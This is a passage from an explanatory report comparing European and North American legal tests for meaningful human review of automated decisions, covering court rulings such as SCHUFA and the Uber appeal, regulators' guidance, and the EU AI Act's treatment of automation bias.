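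In its consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority interprets "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention. Its final guidance from July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

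That requirement is useful because it partly answers Bainbridge's question about what standard a supervisor should use. If an officer has read a letter about a condition that the form had no box for, the officer has information the software did not have, and therefore a reason to disagree with its result.

The rest of the test describes the reviewer's position and qualifications. These requirements are a sensible minimum, but a reviewer can meet them and still miss most errors, as Skitka's students did when the aid gave bad advice.

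### SCHUFA and the score that became the decision

SCHUFA supplies German lenders with scores that predict whether a person will repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

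An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the credit score itself could be the automated decision. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice held that it could, where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could say its score was only a preparatory step in the bank's decision, and the bank could not explain a score whose calculation it had never seen. The court thought this would let companies circumvent Article 22.

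The Wiesbaden court found that too low a score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. The Court of Justice of the European Union looked at how closely the outcome followed the score, and did not ask who worked at the bank, what they could see or how long they spent.

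One advantage of that approach is that a company can write an impressive job description for its reviewers more easily than it can fake thousands of outcomes. It also accounts for how people defer to software, which the German judgment of 2014 had ignored. But a high rate of agreement can come from either careful review or automatic approval. The benefits office's software is right 95% of the time, so an officer who never made a mistake would confirm 76 of 80 recommendations, while one who confirmed everything would confirm all 80. On a day when the software made more errors, the careful officer would reject more recommendations and so look more independent without having worked any harder.

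An external audit found that police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, cites the audit in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) and takes the figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. The figure alone does not show whether they were. An auditor would also need to know what the officers did in the cases that VioGén got wrong.

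### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's human reviewers in a case involving drivers in Britain and Portugal. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers asked for the information that the GDPR entitles people to when they are subject to automated decisions. Uber replied that it had made no such decisions, because a specialist team in Kraków had investigated each signal and two employees had to agree to close an account.

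The Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it on April 4, 2023. The appeal court found that the human contribution had been little more than symbolic, and it put the burden on Uber to show otherwise. Uber had not made clear what influence its employees had on the outcome, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. Nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them, and its messages to them used general, standard wording.

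The court's questions closely follow the regulators' test, but the court also asked whether anyone had listened to the driver. This addition is important because a conversation might have brought out facts the software lacked, such as an innocent reason for an odd route. A conversation also matters for dignity, whatever it brings out, because it gives a person about to lose their work a chance to answer.

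Uber's two-person rule did not change the court's decision. Human factors research supports the court on this point, since teamwork does not prevent automation bias. Two employees who see the same fraud alert and trip data may make the same mistake, unless each reaches a view without knowing the other's.

In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court had already treated automatic deductions from drivers' pay as solely automated decisions. The appeal court extended this reasoning to Ola's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles for drivers, and ordered the company to explain them.

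The drivers won access to information rather than reinstatement. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not disclosed enough about its dismissals and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

Under SCHUFA and the Uber ruling, an organisation may fail to show that a human made a decision if its results follow the software too closely or if it cannot describe what its reviewers do. Neither court asked how many wrong alerts or scores the reviewers had caught, because both cases concerned whether a human had made the decision. An organisation could therefore meet both courts' tests with reviewers who seldom find a mistake.

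### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22, the provision on solely automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which made the change, became law on June 19, 2025, and the government brought the new articles into force on February 5, 2026.

A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act puts into statute roughly what European regulators had already said in guidance, but leaves out their explanation, which referred to authority, competence and a duty to look at all the relevant data. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a future government could require a minimum time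 per case or accept a quick glance as sufficient.

The larger change is that in Britain an organisation may generally take a significant decision by software alone, as long as it tells people about such decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU rule prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. Britain keeps that kind of restriction for decisions that use sensitive data, which would include the health records in a disability claim.

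Critics of the change can fairly object that people now have to ask for the human involvement that the law used to require, and that some will not know they can. But a lender that is allowed to automate decisions openly has less reason to employ someone just to click "confirm", and a few reviewers who properly reconsider contested cases may do more good than many who glance at every case. This argument holds only if people find out about the decision and reviewers actually reconsider it.

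The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, supplies the detail that the Act lacks. In its guidance on AI, written under the old Article 22, the ICO asks for reviewers who weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It also names automation bias as a risk. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. In its audit material, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading data to see whether they object. Few other regulators of automated decisions have proposed a check so close to an experiment. The ICO placed its guidance under review when the Act passed.

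### The Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a looser rule for the EU as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would have listed the situations in which organisations may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The existing text allows automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, which on a strict reading excludes any decision an employee could have taken. The proposal would have settled the argument over this reading by making it irrelevant whether an employee could have taken the decision.

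National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop that change. An explanatory note from April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. The second change survived in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not create a rule. Under that recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The May draft, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), has the same clarification.

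This would relax the rules for banks, which could automate lending decisions even when their staff could make them, and involve a person only when a customer asks. In practice, it would bring the EU closer to the British approach for contracts, while leaving the prohibition in place outside contracts.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament should have one in February, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions agree, the present Article 22 applies.

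### What the legal tests leave out

The EDPS examined the same subject from a human-factors perspective in a 2025 paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. The paper reviews assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, such as that reviewers have real authority or that automation does not affect their judgement, and presents a case against each.

In two of these cases, staff had formal authority to check or override the system, but their working conditions discouraged them from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients'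 declared income with tax records and produced debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to protect the people affected. The last condition is missing from most human factors research, where the experimenter and the participant want the same thing. A Robodebt employee who wanted to meet a target had a different aim from the person receiving the debt notice.

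The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, though the EDPS offers it as good practice.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned the paper into a list of specific measures for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The table compares the checklist with the regulators' guidelines and the Uber ruling, using the conditions for effective supervision that human-factors research suggests.

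| Condition | Regulators' guidelines | Amsterdam appeal court | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Actual influence on the outcome | Written power to override, and to halt the system without reprisal |
| Information | All relevant data | Whether anyone heard the driver | Plain-language reasons and confidence scores |
| Skill | Competence | Qualifications and knowledge | Training on known failures, and periodic tests without the system |
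| Time and workload | None stated | Not examined | Maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during review |
| Feedback on errors | None for reviewers | Not examined | Error detection rate, analysis of overrides and planted errors |

The legal tests cover the first three conditions reasonably well and the last two hardly at all. An officer who handles eighty files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has under six minutes for each. With eight hundred files, the officer would have 34 seconds for each. A regulator could well call the second arrangement a token gesture, but neither the guidelines nor the British Act sets a numerical limit. Under the checklist, the institution should set a quota but chooses the number itself. This is reasonable because, as the EDPS points out, it takes less time to see that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence.

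Leaving out workload is hard to defend whether the law's purpose is to protect dignity or to improve accuracy, because nobody can consider an applicant's circumstances in 34 seconds. The failure to measure error detection is easier to understand. If Article 22 exists so that a human being takes responsibility for judging another, the detection rate is irrelevant. But organisations and governments now also present human review as protection against faulty or biased software, and recital 71 encourages them to care about errors. For that purpose, the most important thing to know is how many errors reviewers catch.

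Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is also hard to prove, because many decisions have no correct answer that an auditor could identify. Planting errors avoids this problem. For example, whoever puts a contradictory medical report in a file knows what the reviewer should notice. Airport security already uses this method. The EDPS describes software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

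Bainbridge opposed artificial failures because operators would stop trusting the system. The objection is serious in a control room, where an operator may have to act on a reading within seconds. It is weaker in an office, where the law calls for a little distrust from the reviewer and a planted false file can do no harm if the office removes it before sending out any decision. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers spot the real ones.

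The EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not for formal compliance, so an EU institution does not break any rule by ignoring the items on workload and error detection. The checklist also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results has a design fault, and should not be put into use until its makers have dealt with the risk. That warning could be useful to any organisation that relies on reviewers.

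## North American rules on human review of algorithmic decisions

A property company might use software that scores rental applications and recommends refusals, with an employee confirming or overriding each recommendation. In California, the company may have no duties to a refused applicant under the rules on automated decisions, because a person was involved. Under a Colorado law due to start in January 2027, it would have to give her an explanation and, if she asked, usually a human review. The Canadian and US federal governments have rules for their own agencies, and these can also apply when a person makes the final decision.

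### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in a significant decision, such as one about housing, lending, jobs, education or healthcare. The agency's board adopted the rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

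A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's part to count as involvement, that person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

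If the property company's employee meets all three conditions, the software falls outside the definition, and the company doesn't have to tell applicants about it in advance, let them opt out or explain afterwards how it worked. Otherwise the company must do all of this, and its advance notice must explain how it uses the software's output, which may include saying what the employee does. The company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider whatever they submit. Employers can use some hiring and work-allocation tools without offering an opt-out or an appeal, provided that the tools work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The agency can fine businesses that breach the regulations, because a breach of the regulations is also a breach of the state's privacy act.

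A law firm's article in the National Law Review tells businesses that enough human involvement lets them avoid "burdensome compliance activities". This incentive could help if it leads companies to hire competent reviewers. But each business judges for itself whether its reviewers qualify. If it decides they do, applicants hear nothing and have no reason to question the decision. The second condition should rule out a quick glance, but the definition sets no minimum review time and does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

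Experience in New York City suggests that this risk is real. A city law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell applicants and publish bias audits. In comments on the California rules, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) cited a study that found notices for only 3% of 391 employers in the city. The others did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools. But according to the study, employers could escape the law by claiming, correctly or not, that they did not rely substantially on the software.

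California first proposed broader rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. Under that definition, the property company could not have avoided the rules just by having a competent employee confirm each refusal. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, asked the agency to limit the opt-out to decisions made without human involvement. The agency applied that limit to the whole definition, and Consumer Reports (2025) called the reduced scope disappointing. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses it considered, will have to follow the rules on automated decisions.

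The agency said it wanted to focus on a "higher-risk" use of the technology, which it took to be use without any human involvement. The Greenlining Institute (2025), which campaigns for racial and economic justice, disputed that assumption and warned the agency about automation bias. It pointed out that appraisers sign off on automated property valuations, managers choose from job applicants whom software has already filtered, and loan officers approve interest rates that an algorithm has set. In its view, discrimination persisted in all three cases. These examples show that a person's presence is a poor reason to drop every other safeguard, and research on automation bias supports the same conclusion. However, the examples do not establish that decisions are equally risky with or without a person involved, because they do not compare the two.

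The agency justified the three conditions by saying they would give businesses clarity. They cover the reviewer's skill, information and authority, but not workload or feedback. The agency also deleted a draft requirement that businesses evaluate in their risk assessments whether human involvement was needed. That evaluation would have been a natural place to ask whether a reviewer could catch the software's mistakes.

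### Canada's impact levels

A federal directive controls how Canadian government departments automate decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, including cases where "an officer makes the final decision". Adding a reviewer therefore does not exempt a department from the directive, though it can exempt a business from California's rules.

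Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. The score places the system at one of four levels:

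| Level | Expected effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None required |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | None required |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person intervenes at set points and makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | As at level III |

Software that renews fishing permits for a national park would probably be at level I. It could issue or refuse a permit by itself, and a mistake would make someone miss a weekend of fishing. Software that recommends refusing a disability pension would probably be at level III or above, so an officer would have to make the final decision. Staff training also increases with the level, from none at level I to recurring courses at level IV. Under the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*,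 level I systems need no special approval, but level IV systems need specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service.

The scoring can undermine the requirement for a human decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, its risk score is reduced by 15%. A system that scores 55% would be at level III, which begins just above 50%, but the reduction would move it to level II. The officer would then no longer have to make the decision, although the consequences for the applicant would be the same. This is defensible if the other safeguards prevent more errors than the officer would, but the questionnaire measures which safeguards exist, not how many errors they prevent.

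The directive requires human involvement in the decisions with the most serious consequences. That makes sense if the aim is for a person to take responsibility, but the seriousness of a decision is a poor guide to whether an officer can spot a bad recommendation. Extra training improves skill, but experts are also prone to automation bias. The directive sets no limit on how many files an officer handles, and its requirements for human involvement do not mention automation bias or vigilance.

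The directive is enforced inside government. The Treasury Board can take administrative measures against a department, but the directive sets no fines and gives applicants no new right to sue. The government has revised it several times. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced changes after a third review, intended to strengthen transparency, accountability and fairness. For a fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed further wording that November.

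### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new act drops the earlier law's impact assessments and its duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains.

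Most of the new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so Coloradans could not yet use the right to review in early December 2026. Only a few provisions, including the attorney general's duty to write detailed rules, took effect when the governor signed it. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay the rest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

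The act applies when software "materially influences" a decision about housing, work, education, lending, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The act would cover the property company's software no matter how carefully the employee checked its recommendations.

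A tool that only summarises or organises information for a human reviewer does not count. This distinction is close to the one the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found between analysing information and selecting an action. The act does not attribute the distinction to research, and it is imperfect, because a summary that leaves out a crucial reference can mislead a reviewer as badly as a low score.

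After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant, available primary evidence. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations and the main factors behind it, and must not "default to the system output".

That last condition comes closest among these four instruments to addressing automation bias in binding text. It is hard to enforce as written, because agreement with the software does not prove that a reviewer defaulted to it. Telling people not to defer is also a weak remedy, since instructions did not prevent automation bias in experiments. The same doubt applies to the written warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires with risk scores in sentencing. The attorney general's rules could make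 the condition testable by requiring reviewers to record their own view of the evidence before they see the software's recommendation.

The company must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. The 2024 law made an exception where review was not technically feasible, but this would rarely have excused a company, since a person can nearly always reread a file. A company can much more easily cite cost as a reason not to offer review, particularly if it refuses thousands of applicants a week.

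Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can go to court, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need an extra two fifths of a full-time post. From 2028 the attorney general must report how many cases the office has brought and how many chances to correct violations it has offered. The act does not require anyone to count how many people ask for a review or how often reviewers change the result, the figures that would show whether the right works.

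### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects. According to a summary on Mondaq, these risks include those from AI that only informs or influences a decision. A system is therefore not exempt just because an official signs off on the decision, although an agency can argue that the output was not a principal basis for it.

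Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact and monitor it. They must train and assess the people who operate it or use its output, and provide human oversight in proportion to the risk. They must also offer remedies or appeals to people harmed by a decision. According to the National Law Review, an agency must stop or pause a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

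The requirement to assess operators as well as train them is useful because an assessment can show that the training did not work. The Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum went further by naming automation bias as a problem that training should combat. Mondaq's list of current practices mentions training and oversight only in general terms.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on a survey of 28 agencies around that date. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, and had moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every system that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring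 plans and no completed independent review.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since office software is seldom the principal basis for a decision about a person. A more serious gap was that the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by matching a photograph against a database.

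An inventory can record that operators had training and that a person oversees the system, but none of the results FedScoop reports shows how often those people caught an error.

### Review before a decision and review on appeal

A person can check a recommendation before anyone acts on it, or reconsider the decision after someone objects. The four instruments combine these in different ways:

| | Before the decision | After the decision | What people hear |
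|---|---|---|---|
| California | Optional, but takes the business outside the rules | Appeal to a person, if the business offers it instead of an opt-out | Notice before use |
| Canada | Required at levels III and IV | Existing routes for challenging a government decision | Notice before the decision and an explanation afterwards |
| Colorado | Not required | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable | Notice before use and again within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
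| M-25-21 | Oversight in proportion to the risk | Remedy or appeal | Depends on the agency |

Review on appeal has advantages for the reviewer. People who think a decision was wrong are more likely to contest it, so errors should be more common among appeals than among all files. People detect errors better when errors are more common. The applicant can also supply facts that the software never had. With fewer files, the reviewer can spend longer on each.

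But reviewers on appeal see only the cases that people bring to them. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 applicants. Half of them learn that they can contest the refusal, a fifth of those do so, and the reviewer corrects nine of the ten cases. The other 91 refusals stand. A perfect reviewer would correct only one more, whereas telling all 100 applicants about their rights would raise the number of corrections to 18 if the same proportion appealed. Appeals also miss errors in the applicant's favour, because nobody contests a decision that benefits them.

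The timing of the notice therefore matters. California's draft would have required businesses to notify people after an adverse decision, but the agency deleted this requirement to reduce the number of notices, reasoning that people would still be told about the software beforehand. However, a business can include that earlier notice in the one it gives when it collects personal data, which an applicant may have clicked through weeks before the refusal. At the federal level, the State Department's inventory had no information about an established appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems.

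Colorado's second notice is better because it must explain the right to review when the person has a reason to use it, but it can still come too late. If a rental applicant learns of her rights 30 days after a refusal, another tenant may already have moved in. In that case, only a check before the refusal could have helped her get the flat.

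## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any AI system it classes as high-risk. The system's maker must also manage its risks, document it and make it accurate enough for its purpose. These requirements apply even if a competent employee reviews the system's output and makes the decision, which would exempt a business from California's rules on automated decisions. The Act became law in 2024, but its oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

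Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device. A system is normally also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or migration control. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

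The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain how to apply Article 6. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes their statement that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose. For example, software that ranks job applicants is still a hiring tool even if a recruiter reads every ranking.

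Under a narrower exception in Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can still influence it, and that no authority checks the provider's judgement before the product goes on sale. The objection is sound, but it matters less for hiring, because the Act as passed in 2024 does not allow this exception for systems that profile people. Software that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

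### Who must do what

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that reads applications for store-manager jobs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends whom to interview. The software company is the provider, meaning the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The chain is the deployer, the body that uses the system. A recruiter at the chain oversees the system.

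A company can be both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, or if it creates an AI agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. An employer that set up its own agent to screen applicants would therefore have to meet the provider's design duties as well as the deployer's duties.

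*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when people misuse the system in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

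Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise this division because the provider chooses the measures without seeing the workplace. The software company may not know that the chain's recruiters also answer phones, or that most applicants in one region have foreign qualifications. The Act requires providers to monitor their products after sale, so the company can learn this later, but no rule obliges the company and the chain to work out the oversight measures together before the first use.

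### The five abilities, applied to the hiring tool

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The recruiter must first be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies (point a). If the provider trained the software mostly on people who had worked in large chains, the recruiter should know that it may undervalue someone who ran an independent shop. Monitoring requires figures on many applicants, because a recruiter reading one file at a time might never notice that an update had halved the scores of part-time workers. The software should therefore report such changes.

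Under point b, the recruiter must be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Here the recruiter might reject a good applicant because the score is 41.

Point c requires that the recruiter can interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of succeeding in the job, a place in the top fifth of this month's applicants, or a close resemblance to past managers. These meanings call for different decisions, and the recruiter cannot tell from the number alone which one is meant.

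The recruiter must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all (point d). The provider can supply a button that moves a rejected applicant to the interview list, but whether the recruiter feels able to press it depends on the chain, which must give the recruiter the necessary authority under Article 26.

Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state (point e). This requirement suits machinery better than hiring tools, but it is still useful for them. If the software sends rejection emails every night, a safe stop should hold back the emails as well as halt the scoring.

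The list covers information, skill and the means to intervene. Like the legal tests under Article 22 of the GDPR, it leaves out time, workload and feedback on errors.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by features such as their faces. A stadium might use it, where the law allows, to spot banned fans. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

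The word "separately" is important because teamwork alone does not prevent automation bias. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25, but if the same high match score sways both, the second reviewer may catch almost none of the first one's mistakes. Requiring both to confirm also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects one true match in ten, the pair will reject 19%.

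The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore drop the second check where a false match might lead to an arrest, even though the stadium would still need two people to confirm a match before turning away a fan.

### What it means that the law names automation bias

Article 14 names only one cognitive bias, automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentions any. They looked for a reason in the drafting history and found little. The term was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021, without much explanation. The fullest explanation is in an opinion in which the European Parliament referred to experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. Parliament also warned that people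 may miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, which is close to Bainbridge's argument. The recital accompanying the final article mentions neither the experiments nor the point about skills.

Because the Act describes automation bias, a provider can hardly argue that over-reliance was unforeseeable. A court deciding whether a provider met the duty will also need evidence from psychology, since the Act's one-line definition leaves out most of what researchers have learned about the bias. For example, the Act refers only to relying on an "output", which may leave out errors of omission. It is unclear whether the duty covers an applicant whom the software never shows to the recruiter.

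Article 14 names only automation bias, which may also distort design. People sometimes trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about Article 14 could encourage recruiters to doubt every score. The chain would then pay for needless corrections, and some applicants whom the software had rightly recommended would lose their interviews.

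Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have made this choice because they preferred occasional human error to a transfer of power to machines. This explanation is coherent but fits the text poorly. The Act's stated purpose for oversight is to reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights, and a wrong human correction can harm an applicant as much as a wrong score. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not give human autonomy as the purpose of oversight.

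### Is awareness a weak remedy?

On its own, the duty in point b is weak. Instructions did not prevent automation bias in earlier experiments, and more recent tests of warnings to people who review algorithmic decisions give little reason to think that warnings will. A provider could add a sentence about automation bias to the manual and claim to have complied. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty this way.

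A notice does little to prevent automation bias because of what causes it. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for results, training, workload, the complexity of the task, the social environment and the way the interface presents information. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, most of the training and much of the rest. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties.

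Defenders of the Act can reply that point b is one of several requirements. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a design that reliably leads recruiters to accept its output uncritically does not meet that test, whatever the manual contains. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves read the article as requiring measures that work. They also argue that the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26 should include whatever deployers can do to make their staff aware of the bias.

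Article 9 goes further. Its second paragraph, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and adopt measures against them. If the supermarket's software is meant to assist recruiters, approving everything is a foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate and, where appropriate, training for deployers. The provider must consider how much the deployer's staff are likely to know and where they will probably use the system. An interface that hides the score until the recruiter has recorded a view would satisfy these duties better than a warning.

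This reply works for the software's design but only partly for the workplace. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, so it can't require the chain to hire another recruiter. The provider could write a limit into its instructions, such as no more than 60 applications per recruiter per day, and Article 26 would then require the chain to follow it. But a company that sells its software as a way to save labour has a commercial reason to leave such a limit out.

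### Proving that oversight failed

To penalise a provider under point b, an authority would have to show a lack of awareness, which is a state of mind. Courts establish other states of mind, such as criminal intent, but Laux and Ruschemeier think automation bias is harder to establish because one decision rarely reveals it. A recruiter who rejected a strong applicant to whom the software gave a low score may have deferred to the software or disliked the application.

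A pattern of decisions is better evidence of automation bias than a single decision, and the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. If the logs showed that a recruiter had confirmed 300 rejections at an average of five seconds each, an expert could conclude that nobody had read the applications. Laux and Ruschemeier expect such testimony to be the practical way to prove the bias for now. Re-running the recruiter's work as an experiment after a complaint would probably cost too much. A standard psychological test for automation bias might help one day, but researchers still disagree about how well a comparable test for unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour.

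Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts apply mainly to proof after the event. Before selling a system, the provider can plant errors in test applications and count how many recruiters notice them. They accept that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision could still count as solely automated under data protection law if the result in practice followed the system's score, even if the provider and deployer had met Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

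### Can oversight make decisions fairer?

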